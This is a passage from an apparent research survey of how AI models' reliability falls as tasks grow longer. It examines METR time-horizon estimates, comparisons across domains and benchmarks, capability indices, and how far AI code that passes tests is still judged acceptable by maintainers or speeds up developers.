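Unrelated tasks can interfere with each other in stronger models as well. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them in one prompt. With ten questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell about seven percentage points below its accuracy on single questions. Most smaller open models lost more. The researchers measured single-question accuracy again in fresh runs, so lucky guesses during selection could not cause the drop.

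Li and colleagues trace the errors to the models reasoning less about each question. In the open models, the reasoning per question shrank roughly as a power of the number of questions, with a median exponent of −0.54. With ten questions, each would get about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. The models can still answer easy questions with that much reasoning, but they start to fail on questions that need more. Accuracy did not suffer on two sets of questions that need little reasoning.

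A single correction for the number of tasks would hide large differences. Each model did worse on largely the same questions across different prompt sizes (a correlation of 0.81), but different models mostly failed on different questions (0.24). A correction measured on one model would therefore be a poor guide to which tasks another would fail.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found a similar effect when the same problem appeared after irrelevant text, in a longer conversation or as part of a larger task: reasoning was up to 74% shorter, with less double-checking. But shorter reasoning can't fully explain Zhao's results. When the task doubled in length, output per step fell from 54 tokens to 48 on his independent sums, but rose from 144 to 195 on the chain, where accuracy dropped anyway.

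### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's own mistakes can also make later steps harder. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no plan or outside knowledge, so failures came from errors in carrying out the steps.

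The accuracy of each step was not constant. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns when it answered without reasoning first. If accuracy were constant, as in Ord's half-life model, success would fall to 50% after 69 steps at 99% accuracy and after 693 at 99.9%, so small gains on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

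To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. Much larger models largely avoided the drop seen with a perfect history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. When the Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, earlier errors no longer had this effect, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

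Reasoning also allowed much longer chains within a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, or about one error per 10,000 steps if the error rate is constant. These are 2025 results, and newer models may do better. But Zhao's two models also reasoned before answering, so reasoning does not remove every effect of length.

As a task gets longer, a model's accuracy can fall faster on some parts of each step than on others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, on 20 ledgers of 400 records each. For each record, the model had to update a counter, add two numbers and recognise codes it had already seen. It made no counter errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on the sums stayed at about 0.4% per step. Its error rate on recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half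 of each ledger to 1.1% in the second.

Even that rise came partly from a change in the mix of cases. When a code had first appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed the repeat no more often late in the ledger than early on. But repeats from 150 or 300 records earlier were harder, and they could only occur later in the ledger. The model also mistook new codes for old ones once in the first half and 39 times in the second. An average over all the errors would suggest a general decline that the counter and the sums did not show.

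The counter also went wrong in all 20 ledgers when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record. In a separate experiment, he secretly added ten to one of the model's recorded counts, and the model carried the error forward every time. Repeating the correct count before each record fixed the error within two steps.

### Longer tasks for agents

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, extended agent tasks in four domains: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They either inserted extra steps that the agent couldn't skip or combined several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, and in all four domains success fell on average as the tasks got longer. Success collapsed after small extensions on websites but held up for longer on operating systems and databases.

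For the robot tasks, which involve moving coloured cubes with two arms, they report these success rates:

| Model | Shortest tasks | Second level | Third level | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93% | 41% | 26% | 7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96% | 26% | 11% | 4% |

A constant error rate could explain the first drop only if the second level required about 12 times as much work as the first for GPT-5-mini and 36 times as much for Claude, which seems implausible for a small extension. But the samples look small, because every rate is a multiple of 1/27, which would fit nine tasks run three times. Combining tasks also adds work, such as checking that one cube hasn't knocked over another. Since Wang and colleagues scored only the final result, we can't tell whether the original steps became harder or the added ones were already hard.

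The choice of starting tasks may exaggerate the decline on websites and operating systems. Wang and colleagues began in both settings with tasks on which GPT-5-mini had scored 100% in a baseline run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so its success rate might have fallen somewhat on a second attempt even if the tasks had not been lengthened.

Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), 19 models had an average pass rate of 92.9% on single tasks and 74.4% on chains of 20 subtasks, though the chains came from only a few simulated settings. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which has models write working 3D simulations, found that GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The decline was much smaller when the same model ran inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI. The effect of length therefore depends partly on the software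 around a model, although *ExeWorldBench* uses different tasks at different lengths.

*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) introduces 105 tasks in which an agent has to use the results of one segment in the next. None of the six current models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed half of them. These tasks are more realistic than chained sums, but the agents attempted later segments only after earlier ones. Because the later segments weren't also run as separate tasks, the result can't show how much harder the earlier work made them.

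### From steps to human time

None of these experiments measures how long a person would need, so their results can't be used to correct METR's time horizons. Doubling the number of sums in a task may not affect its difficulty in the same way as doubling the length of a software task. Even an agent's steps can be counted in different ways. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. It also describes a run of 98 actions in 22 minutes, only two of which changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

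A task with many operations may not require a long interaction either. Huang and colleagues distinguish the amount of work in a task from its depth, the number of turns an agent must take in sequence because it has to read one result before choosing the next command. They audited existing sets of automatically generated tasks and found that 94% of the tasks a model could solve took no more than three turns. An agent can often finish such tasks with one long script, so we would learn little about sustained work by adding operations to them.

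In Zhao's results, the first steps were harder with the longer lists. The same may be true for an agent working on METR's software tasks, if the tasks that take people longer also start with more files or longer instructions. If the extra work appears only later, the effect may be smaller.

Evaluators could check this without running every task at two lengths if they had tasks with comparable beginnings and recorded whether each run was still correct at a fixed point. Zhao tried this with his existing data by using half the instances at one length and the rest at the other. Across 200 random splits, the test detected the length effect every time in the replication and 76% of the time in the decomposition experiment. Real software tasks would be harder to match, and judging whether half-finished work is still correct may require an expert.

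## Comparisons across domains and benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from software tasks. Before applying them to other work, a forecaster needs to know how long the time horizon is in the new domain and how fast it is growing. If two domains have different horizons but the same doubling time, one stays a fixed number of months behind the other. If their doubling times differ, the gap keeps changing, so no single correction will stay accurate for long.

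### METR's nine benchmarks

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. It chose benchmarks with some evidence of how long the tasks take people and with scores for many leading models. If the scores were split by task or difficulty, METR fitted its usual curve, with an extra term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If there was only an overall score, it used the slope of the curve fitted to its software tasks, as described earlier.

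Software, contest mathematics and science questions all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an agent operates a screen or web page as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was a little under two years behind.

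The doubling time was about three months for contest mathematics and about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. At those rates, the ratio between their horizons changes more than tenfold each year. Applying software's growth rate in 2025 would therefore have produced a modest error for mathematics and a very large one for driving.

Some of the apparent similarity in growth comes from the method. Suppose the log-odds of success on tasks of any given length rise by *g* a month. In METR's formula, the doubling time is then

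$$T = \frac{\beta \ln 2}{g}$$

For the same improvement in test results, halving the slope *β* halves the estimated doubling time. Where METR borrowed *β* from software, the estimated growth rate therefore depends on software too. METR could check the effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope than METR's own tasks. Horizons on LiveCodeBench appeared to grow faster with the borrowed slope than with the true one. METR could not do the same check for OSWorld, the main test of computer use, because only overall scores were available.

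The figure for contest mathematics has a different weakness. METR had no timings of contestants, so it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. It then divided each time by the share of people who would answer correctly, from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, which widened the range from fivefold to nearly fiftyfold. More than half of the doublings between the easiest and hardest questions therefore come from this adjustment. Without it, the doubling time might be around seven months, still far below the 20 months for driving. The comparison is rough in any case, because the driving figure comes from the time between failures and involves no success curve.

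METR treats any single benchmark's result as noisy and gives more weight to the overall pattern across benchmarks. In its most recent statement on the question, on its current results page, METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Physical work is an extreme case. In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, when the slightly newer Claude Opus 4.5 had a software horizon of nearly five hours.

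### Computer use and cybersecurity since 2025

By the first half of 2026, leading models had little room left to improve on the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across email, a bank website and an old report. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model in the June results, completed 20.6% of these tasks, whereas models of its generation scored 79–83% on the original benchmark.

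We can use these results to roughly update METR's gap. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks under 45 minutes. If those tasks take half an hour on average and METR's software slope applies, the 50% horizon for computer use was about seven minutes. On the original OSWorld, 80% success on two-minute tasks gives a horizon of about ten minutes. METR's software horizon for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 70 to 100 times as long. The gap was therefore about as wide as in 2025, so the two horizons had probably grown at similar rates.

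METR's slope also looks reasonable for the new tasks. It predicts that 22% success at half an hour falls to 6% or 7% at two and a half hours. No model in *OSWorld 2.0* exceeded 10% on tasks of about that length, and none of the models shown completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

The paper concludes that software trends transfer only partially to computer use, because many tasks that are quick for people were hard for the agents. For example, a person can easily close a pop-up that keeps moving, but an agent working from occasional screenshots clicks where the pop-up used to be. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. But these percentages fit a group of just nine tasks, which would mean four were hard and one was easy. The tasks support the idea that the time a person needs doesn't fully capture how hard a task is for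 an agent, but there are too few of them to measure the size of the gap.

Scores have risen since June, but sources report them in two forms. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* charts the completion rate, which is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint, and also describes a partial score, which is the average share of checkpoints passed. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, a results tracker, lists Claude Opus 5 with a partial score of 68% and a completion rate of 31%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for that model, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial scores, since they are close to other models' partial scores and far above any of the completion rates.

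No fixed ratio converts partial scores into completion rates. In June, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both had partial scores of about 49%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18%. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) repeated METR's factor of 40 to 100 in November 2026, when the data behind it were more than a year old. The factor may still have been about right, but checking it with either kind of score would require results by task length for the newest models.

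Cybersecurity is a better test of whether growth rates carry over, because several groups have applied METR's method to it. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) reports a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models in June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months. In early 2026, Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, measured horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6, according to Import AI (2026).

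That is a rise of nearly five doublings in about eight months, when the measured trend allows for fewer than two. Most of the jump must come from something other than the trend. The earlier study used only one attempt per task, and the newer one involved ten professional security experts and gave the models a budget of two million tokens, as The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* explains. Different tasks and human times could also account for much of it. The doubling times, however, are close together:

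| Estimate | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Extending cyber task horizons*, June 2025 | 6 minutes at 50% success | About 5 months |
| Lyptus, from models since 2019 | 3.1–3.2 hours at 50% success | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, from models since 2024 | 3.1–3.2 hours at 50% success | 5.7 months |

The UK's AI Security Institute tracks 80% horizons on its own set of security tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the doubling time since late 2024 is 4.7 months, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks at the same success rate and over a similar period. Leaving out any one model moves the cyber figure only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. (The institute's previous estimate had been eight months, and two later models were well above even the faster trend.)

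These horizons depend heavily on the test conditions. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Opus 4.6's cyber horizon in the Lyptus results is about a quarter of its software horizon from METR, but the difference in token budgets alone might explain the gap. It seems defensible to assume that software and cybersecurity horizons grow at the same rate, but not that they are the same length.

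### Where human time predicts little

METR's method works only if longer tasks are harder for AI. When it had enough data to fit a slope, METR excluded a benchmark if doubling the length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for more than half of the models. Video questions failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that decline and estimated that success would not fall below 50% until videos lasted more than 1,000 minutes.

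METR tested whether irrelevant material in long videos was hiding an effect of length on difficulty. It ran the small model GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts changed the success rate by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −2.1 to 0.3). METR suggests that a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video.

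Video length is also a poor measure of human time, since a person can skip through a recording. METR's definition of a task excludes similar kinds of length. METR considers solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done 1,000 times. It doesn't consider searching a ten-million-word text a long task either, because many people could divide the work.

Price was no better as a stand-in for task length. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, consists of freelance software jobs with the amounts clients paid. Expensive jobs should take longer, but the success rate of OpenAI's model o1 had no significant correlation with price. This surprised METR because the work resembles its own software tasks, where success depends heavily on length. METR still had no explanation in January 2026.

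The link can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, human time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's results but had little relation to those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A slope estimated on older models would have been wrong for newer ones.

The best evidence on ordinary office and professional work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves, keeping only those where a language model could save at least 10% of the time by GPT-4's estimate. They wrote up to two realistic examples of each task and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the job then estimated how long the task takes and judged whether a manager would accept the answer without edits.

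The models passed 60% of the time. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues got a slope of −1.08 from METR's data, which is four times as steep.

Mertens and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the difference. Dropping METR's shortest tasks barely changed its slope. Random errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Pooling the 41 models could also have flattened the curve, but curves fitted to single models were mostly no steeper. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks tend to have definite right answers.

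That seems likely, but the format of the test may matter too. Every example had to fit in a prompt, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. When a task takes a person several days, they may spend much of that time finding information or talking to people, but the test supplied the information at the start.

#### Slopes within job families

Mertens and colleagues also fitted a separate slope for each of 22 job families and concluded that the relation between length and success in one family can't be applied to another. The estimates run from −0.39 for personal care to 0.21 for farming, fishing and forestry. However, many of the groups are small. The farming estimate has a standard error of 0.43, and the estimate for legal work is 0.07 with a standard error of 0.20.

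If all 22 families had the same slope, chance would produce a spread this wide about 12% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published standard errors. The true slopes may well differ, but probably by much less than the estimates do. The partial pooling formula given earlier moves the estimated slope for legal work from 0.07 to about −0.16, close to the average for all families.

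In the same table, job family confounds the effect of task length. Families with longer tasks generally have lower success rates, so pooling them makes length look more important than it is within a family. For example, the models passed 55% of architecture and engineering tasks, which take 21 hours on average, and 68% of healthcare support tasks, which take 1.3 hours. The precision-weighted average of the slopes within families is about −0.18, compared with a pooled slope of −0.27, so roughly a third of the pooled slope comes from differences between kinds of job.

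#### A short doubling time from slow improvement

On these tasks, the horizon of leading models doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in most of METR's estimates, but success rates rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures describe the same data, in which the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat. A small rise in such a curve greatly increases the task length at which it crosses any given success rate.

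According to the formula for *T*, if success had improved at the same pace but the slope had been −1.08, as in METR's data, the doubling time would have been four times as long, or about 11 months. The flat slope also puts horizons at different success rates implausibly far apart. With a slope of −0.27, the 50% horizon is about 140,000 times the 80% horizon, so a model with an 80% horizon of five minutes would have a 50% horizon of more than five working years.

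Doubling times are shorter for office work than for software, but much of the difference comes from the slopes. Ranking domains by doubling time is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving faster at office work. Mertens and colleagues recognise this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

Even within this dataset, the slope depends on which models are in the sample. Newer leading models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length (slopes of −0.28 and −0.27). Large models had a steeper slope than small ones (−0.32 against −0.23) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks. A forecaster therefore couldn't use a trend across release dates to estimate how much a larger model would help with long tasks.

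### Tasks that are cheap to check

It may be better to divide tasks by how easy they are to verify and how many new ideas they need than by subject matter. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that AI agents are strongest on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas. Verification matters partly because developers train models by having them attempt many tasks and rewarding successes, which is much easier if a program can score the attempts. If Greenblatt is right, horizons measured on easily checked tasks will overstate the length of tasks that agents can complete when the work is hard to check or needs original thinking.

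METR has suggested something similar about MirrorCode, a separate set of coding tasks on which agents do better than on the time-horizon suite. MirrorCode tasks have a precise specification that agents can check their work against, and AI companies may already train on similar tasks. If the specification explains the better results, agents should also do well on other work that has one, but if training explains them, the advantage could spread to any type of task that companies decide to train on next.

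A later analysis of METR's suite found almost no sign of such a split. GPT-5.4 explored each HCAST and RE-Bench task and labeled it on about 25 features, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether an agent can easily check its score and whether the task requires a new idea. The researcher then compared the success rates of four models from late 2025 and early 2026 with the rates that METR's curve predicts for tasks of that length. If easy checking helps, models should succeed more often than the curve predicts on tasks that allow it.

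Before the analysis, the researcher picked three combinations of features as the most promising. Their effects were small, with wide margins of error, and one went in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a larger set of features, only one had a significant effect in the expected direction, and it was barely significant, on one of three measures. That feature was whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows.

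This is only weak evidence against Greenblatt's idea. METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can score, so it includes few of the tasks on which AI should do badly. An analysis of the suite alone can't measure how it differs from other work. GPT-5.4 may also have labeled some features incorrectly, and errors in the human times add noise to the comparison with the curve. The researcher still believes the split is real and suspects that several overlapping factors cause it.

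Comparisons between domains have the same limitation. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. If ease of checking matters more than subject, most of the domains METR compared belong to a single subpopulation, and their similar doubling times are weak evidence about work that is hard to score. Mertens and colleagues' tasks are a partial exception because experienced workers judged the answers. Progress on those tasks was steady, but the relation between task length and success was very different.

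### One index for many benchmarks

A single capability index rests on the assumption that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. There is good evidence for this. The straight-line relation in *BRIDGE* accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The paper also applied the relation to four other benchmarks, which cover software repairs, machine-learning contests, professional work and security challenges.

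The risky step is applying the relation from METR's tasks to other kinds of work. If horizons for computer use are 50 times shorter than for software, a computer task that takes a person two minutes is about as hard for AI as a software task that takes a person 100 minutes. *BRIDGE*'s method would then estimate that the computer task also takes a person 100 minutes.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested whether economic benchmarks measure something that a general index misses. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 421 configurations (each a single model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. Zhu's main tests used only the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

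Zhu first applied factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden scores, or factors, that explain why results on different benchmarks rise and fall together. In a three-factor model, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks share. Under a rule fixed in advance, a factor counted only if it was stronger than random data would produce, and only one was. The four economic benchmarks therefore had no factor of their own. They did group together when Zhu kept three factors, but the estimates were imprecise.

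The number of factors a study finds depends a good deal on its method. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 tests, and another that found eight in 60 models' results on 44 benchmarks. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly strong to stand out from chance.

In the other test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining 11. The average score on those 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden economic scores. Three factors explained 81%, which reduced the squared error by about a sixth. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, and the average gain was similar for the other eight.

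The general index works well but discards some useful information. Using that information improved predictions with linear methods but worsened them with methods that use decision trees, which predicted the economic scores less accurately overall. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors, so a forecaster with only academic benchmarks might not predict economic scores nearly as well.

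Release date explained about half of the variation in the dominant factor, since newer models tend to do better on everything. When Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicts, the dominant factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the confidence interval for the drop included zero. This common improvement over time can't help a buyer choose between models released in the same month.

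A more serious problem for forecasts is that domains can share a strong common factor and still grow at very different rates. In the invented example from earlier, one domain's horizon doubles every four months and the other's every 20 months. Both rise in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they correlate perfectly across models and a single factor explains all the variation. Yet a forecast that uses one pooled growth rate gets further off for both domains over time. Factor analysis doesn't show this because it standardises the scores on every benchmark before comparing them, which removes the differences in level and growth rate.

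### Subtasks that get worse

Larger models can score higher overall than smaller ones while doing worse on some types of question. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 open models from four families and compared larger and smaller models in the same family. The largest model usually had the best or nearly the best overall score. But in 375 of 10,434 comparisons on specific types of question, the smaller model got at least five more questions right.

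With so many comparisons, some of the 375 must be due to chance. Only 133 would be significant at the usual 5% level if considered alone, and Saxena and colleagues treat those tests as exploratory. The strongest cases are harder to attribute to chance. For example, on questions that ask for the missing piece of a picture, the Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters correctly answered 44 that the 32-billion-parameter model got wrong, while the reverse happened 11 times. If the two models were equally good at these questions, a result this lopsided in the smaller model's favour would occur about once in 230,000 comparisons.

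Thirteen types of question showed reversals in at least three of the four families, which also suggests that something about the questions is responsible. However, models in a family can differ in training data and in how they process images, so size may not be the cause. Saxena and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning. As model size increased, accuracy mostly fluctuated instead of falling steadily, so a forecaster couldn't just replace the general upward trend with a downward one for these questions.

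### Rankings from incomplete results

An index also has to handle missing scores. Developers and evaluators rarely run every model on every benchmark, as the drop from 421 to 96 configurations in Zhu's data illustrates. A simple average then favors models that happened to be tested on easier benchmarks, just as the changed mix of tasks distorted the comparison in the earlier discussion of Simpson's paradox.

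Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this problem with invented systems whose true abilities were known. When every system was tested on every item, a simple average ranked them perfectly. In the worst of four scenarios, eight security products faced different sets of attacks and a third of the results were missing. The correlation between the average-based ranking and the true one fell to 0.81. The average placed the true second-best product, which had mostly faced sophisticated attacks, fifth, and placed the true third-best, which had faced easier ones, first.

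Item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of the attacks, restored the correct order. Its rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.996 with the true ones across all four scenarios. This is a reason to prefer an index like Epoch's to a plain average of whatever scores are available.

However, Kang generated the results from the same type of statistical model that he then used to recover the ranking, one that gives each system a single ability. Real AI systems can be strong in one area and weak in another. In June, *OSWorld 2.0* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 51% and Opus 4.7 scored 44% on tasks that need precise visual work, while GPT-5.5 scored 43% and Opus 4.7 scored 52% on tasks that require knowing when to ask the user. The second difference comes from only six tasks, but it illustrates the problem. If evaluators tested GPT-5.5 mainly on visual tasks, a single-ability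 model would treat its visual skill as general ability and overestimate its results on the missing tasks.

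## From benchmark scores to real work

People often read METR's time-horizon graph as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR warns against this reading, partly because most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks that a program can score, and agents did worse on METR's messier tasks. To use the graph this way anyway, a forecaster needs a discount, a number for how much useful work a given score represents. The most direct way to estimate it is to measure both score and usefulness on the same work.

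### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

In open-source software, automated tests check whether a change to the code works, and a project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large projects. The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent did not see the tests that the human author had written.

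Its solutions passed all of those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). This is close to the roughly 44% that METR's curve for a 59-minute time horizon predicts at 1.3 hours. METR then read 15 of the solutions in full and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't correctly implement the core function.

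By this measure the discount is 100%, but METR also estimated how long a person would need to repair each solution. The average was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for solutions that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. Both projects are large and mature, with strict standards, so the agent's work might be more acceptable in other projects.

In the 2025 study, METR itself judged the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues with automated tests. They reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models, covering 95 issues, without being told who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by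 0.68, which makes 100% equal to the acceptance rate of the human solutions.

On this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The published counts imply an average pass rate of about 56%, so the ratio of accepted to passing work is roughly 0.57. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points and the ratio is about 0.37. Fussiness over small details doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the results were very similar when METR counted as accepted any solution that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human solutions met that bar.

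Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests attached to a human fix may check for that fix and reject other valid ones. This would make the discount too large, because METR counted everything that failed the tests as unacceptable. But when maintainers reviewed 31 failing solutions to 27 issues, they found a wrongly rejected solution for only one issue.

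#### Differences between models

The ratio varies between models. According to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*, maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing solutions, depending on the model. Each model had only 30 to 63 passing solutions, which gives its ratio a standard error of six to nine percentage points, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

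The differences look much larger after conversion to time horizons:

| Model | Solutions passing tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
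| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests almost equally often, but Claude's time horizon was four times as long by the maintainers' standard. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality. Applying a discount estimated from Claude models to GPT-5's test results would have made GPT-5 look much more useful than it was.

These horizons are rough. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so most of the maintainers' figures are extrapolations. Converting success rates to horizons also makes any difference look bigger. With *β* = 0.8, a fall in success from 56% to 21% (the average unadjusted acceptance rate) is a ratio of 0.37, but it corresponds to a horizon one-seventh as long.

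#### Differences between projects

The discount also differed between the three projects. The table gives the adjusted gap in percentage points and how much more slowly acceptance rose than the test pass rate from mid-2024 to late 2025. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Project | Gap | Shortfall in growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
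| pytest | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |
| All three | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |

A rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that if the true gap were the same everywhere, chance would produce a spread this wide about one time in a thousand. But Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so a strict project would look the same as a strict reviewer. METR had only 47 human solutions across all three projects, too few to measure each reviewer's strictness well.

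The pooled growth figure of 9.6 points doesn't describe any of the projects. Acceptance fell further behind in two of them and seems to have been catching up in scikit-learn, although that estimate is only slightly larger than its standard error. METR treats the slower overall growth as weak evidence, and the pooled figure shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the sample includes only models that were the best available at release.

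It is harder to tell whether the discount depends on the size of the task. The human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average in the 2026 study and more than 500 in the 2025 one. Maintainers accepted about 37% of passing solutions to the small tasks, while none of the four passing solutions to the large tasks was mergeable. But if the true rate were 37% for both sizes, all four would still be rejected 16% of the time. METR also counted missing tests as a fault in 2025 but told the maintainers to ignore them in 2026, so the standards differed.

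### Trials with developers

Even a merged AI solution may not save time, because a developer still has to give instructions and check the result. METR measured the effect on time in early 2025, in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. It randomly allowed or barred AI use on each of 246 tasks from the developers' own projects. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI.

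The result surprised METR because the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues unaided. Repair times from METR's 2025 study suggest how both could be true. Repairing an agent's solution took an estimated 42 minutes, and a person took 78 minutes (1.3 hours) to do the whole task. Using the agent therefore saves time only if instructing it, waiting for it and reading its code take less than 36 minutes. If those steps take 20 minutes, the developer finishes about a fifth sooner than without AI, and if they take 50 minutes, the task takes 18% longer.

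METR says that converting a horizon into a speed-up would require data on each of these activities, for instance from screen recordings, at each combination of task length and horizon. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

#### Tasks that never enter the trial

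METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes developers in its follow-up trial withholding tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial, but it can't correct for the tasks developers left out.

Withholding tasks from a trial can reverse its result. Suppose that every task takes 100 minutes without AI, and that AI cuts half of them to 50 minutes and lengthens the other half to 120. Across all tasks, AI reduces the average time by 15%, to 85 minutes. But if developers withhold four out of five of the tasks that AI speeds up, those tasks make up only a sixth of the trial. The average time with AI is then 108 minutes, and AI appears to slow developers down by 8%, even though its effect on each kind of task is the same.

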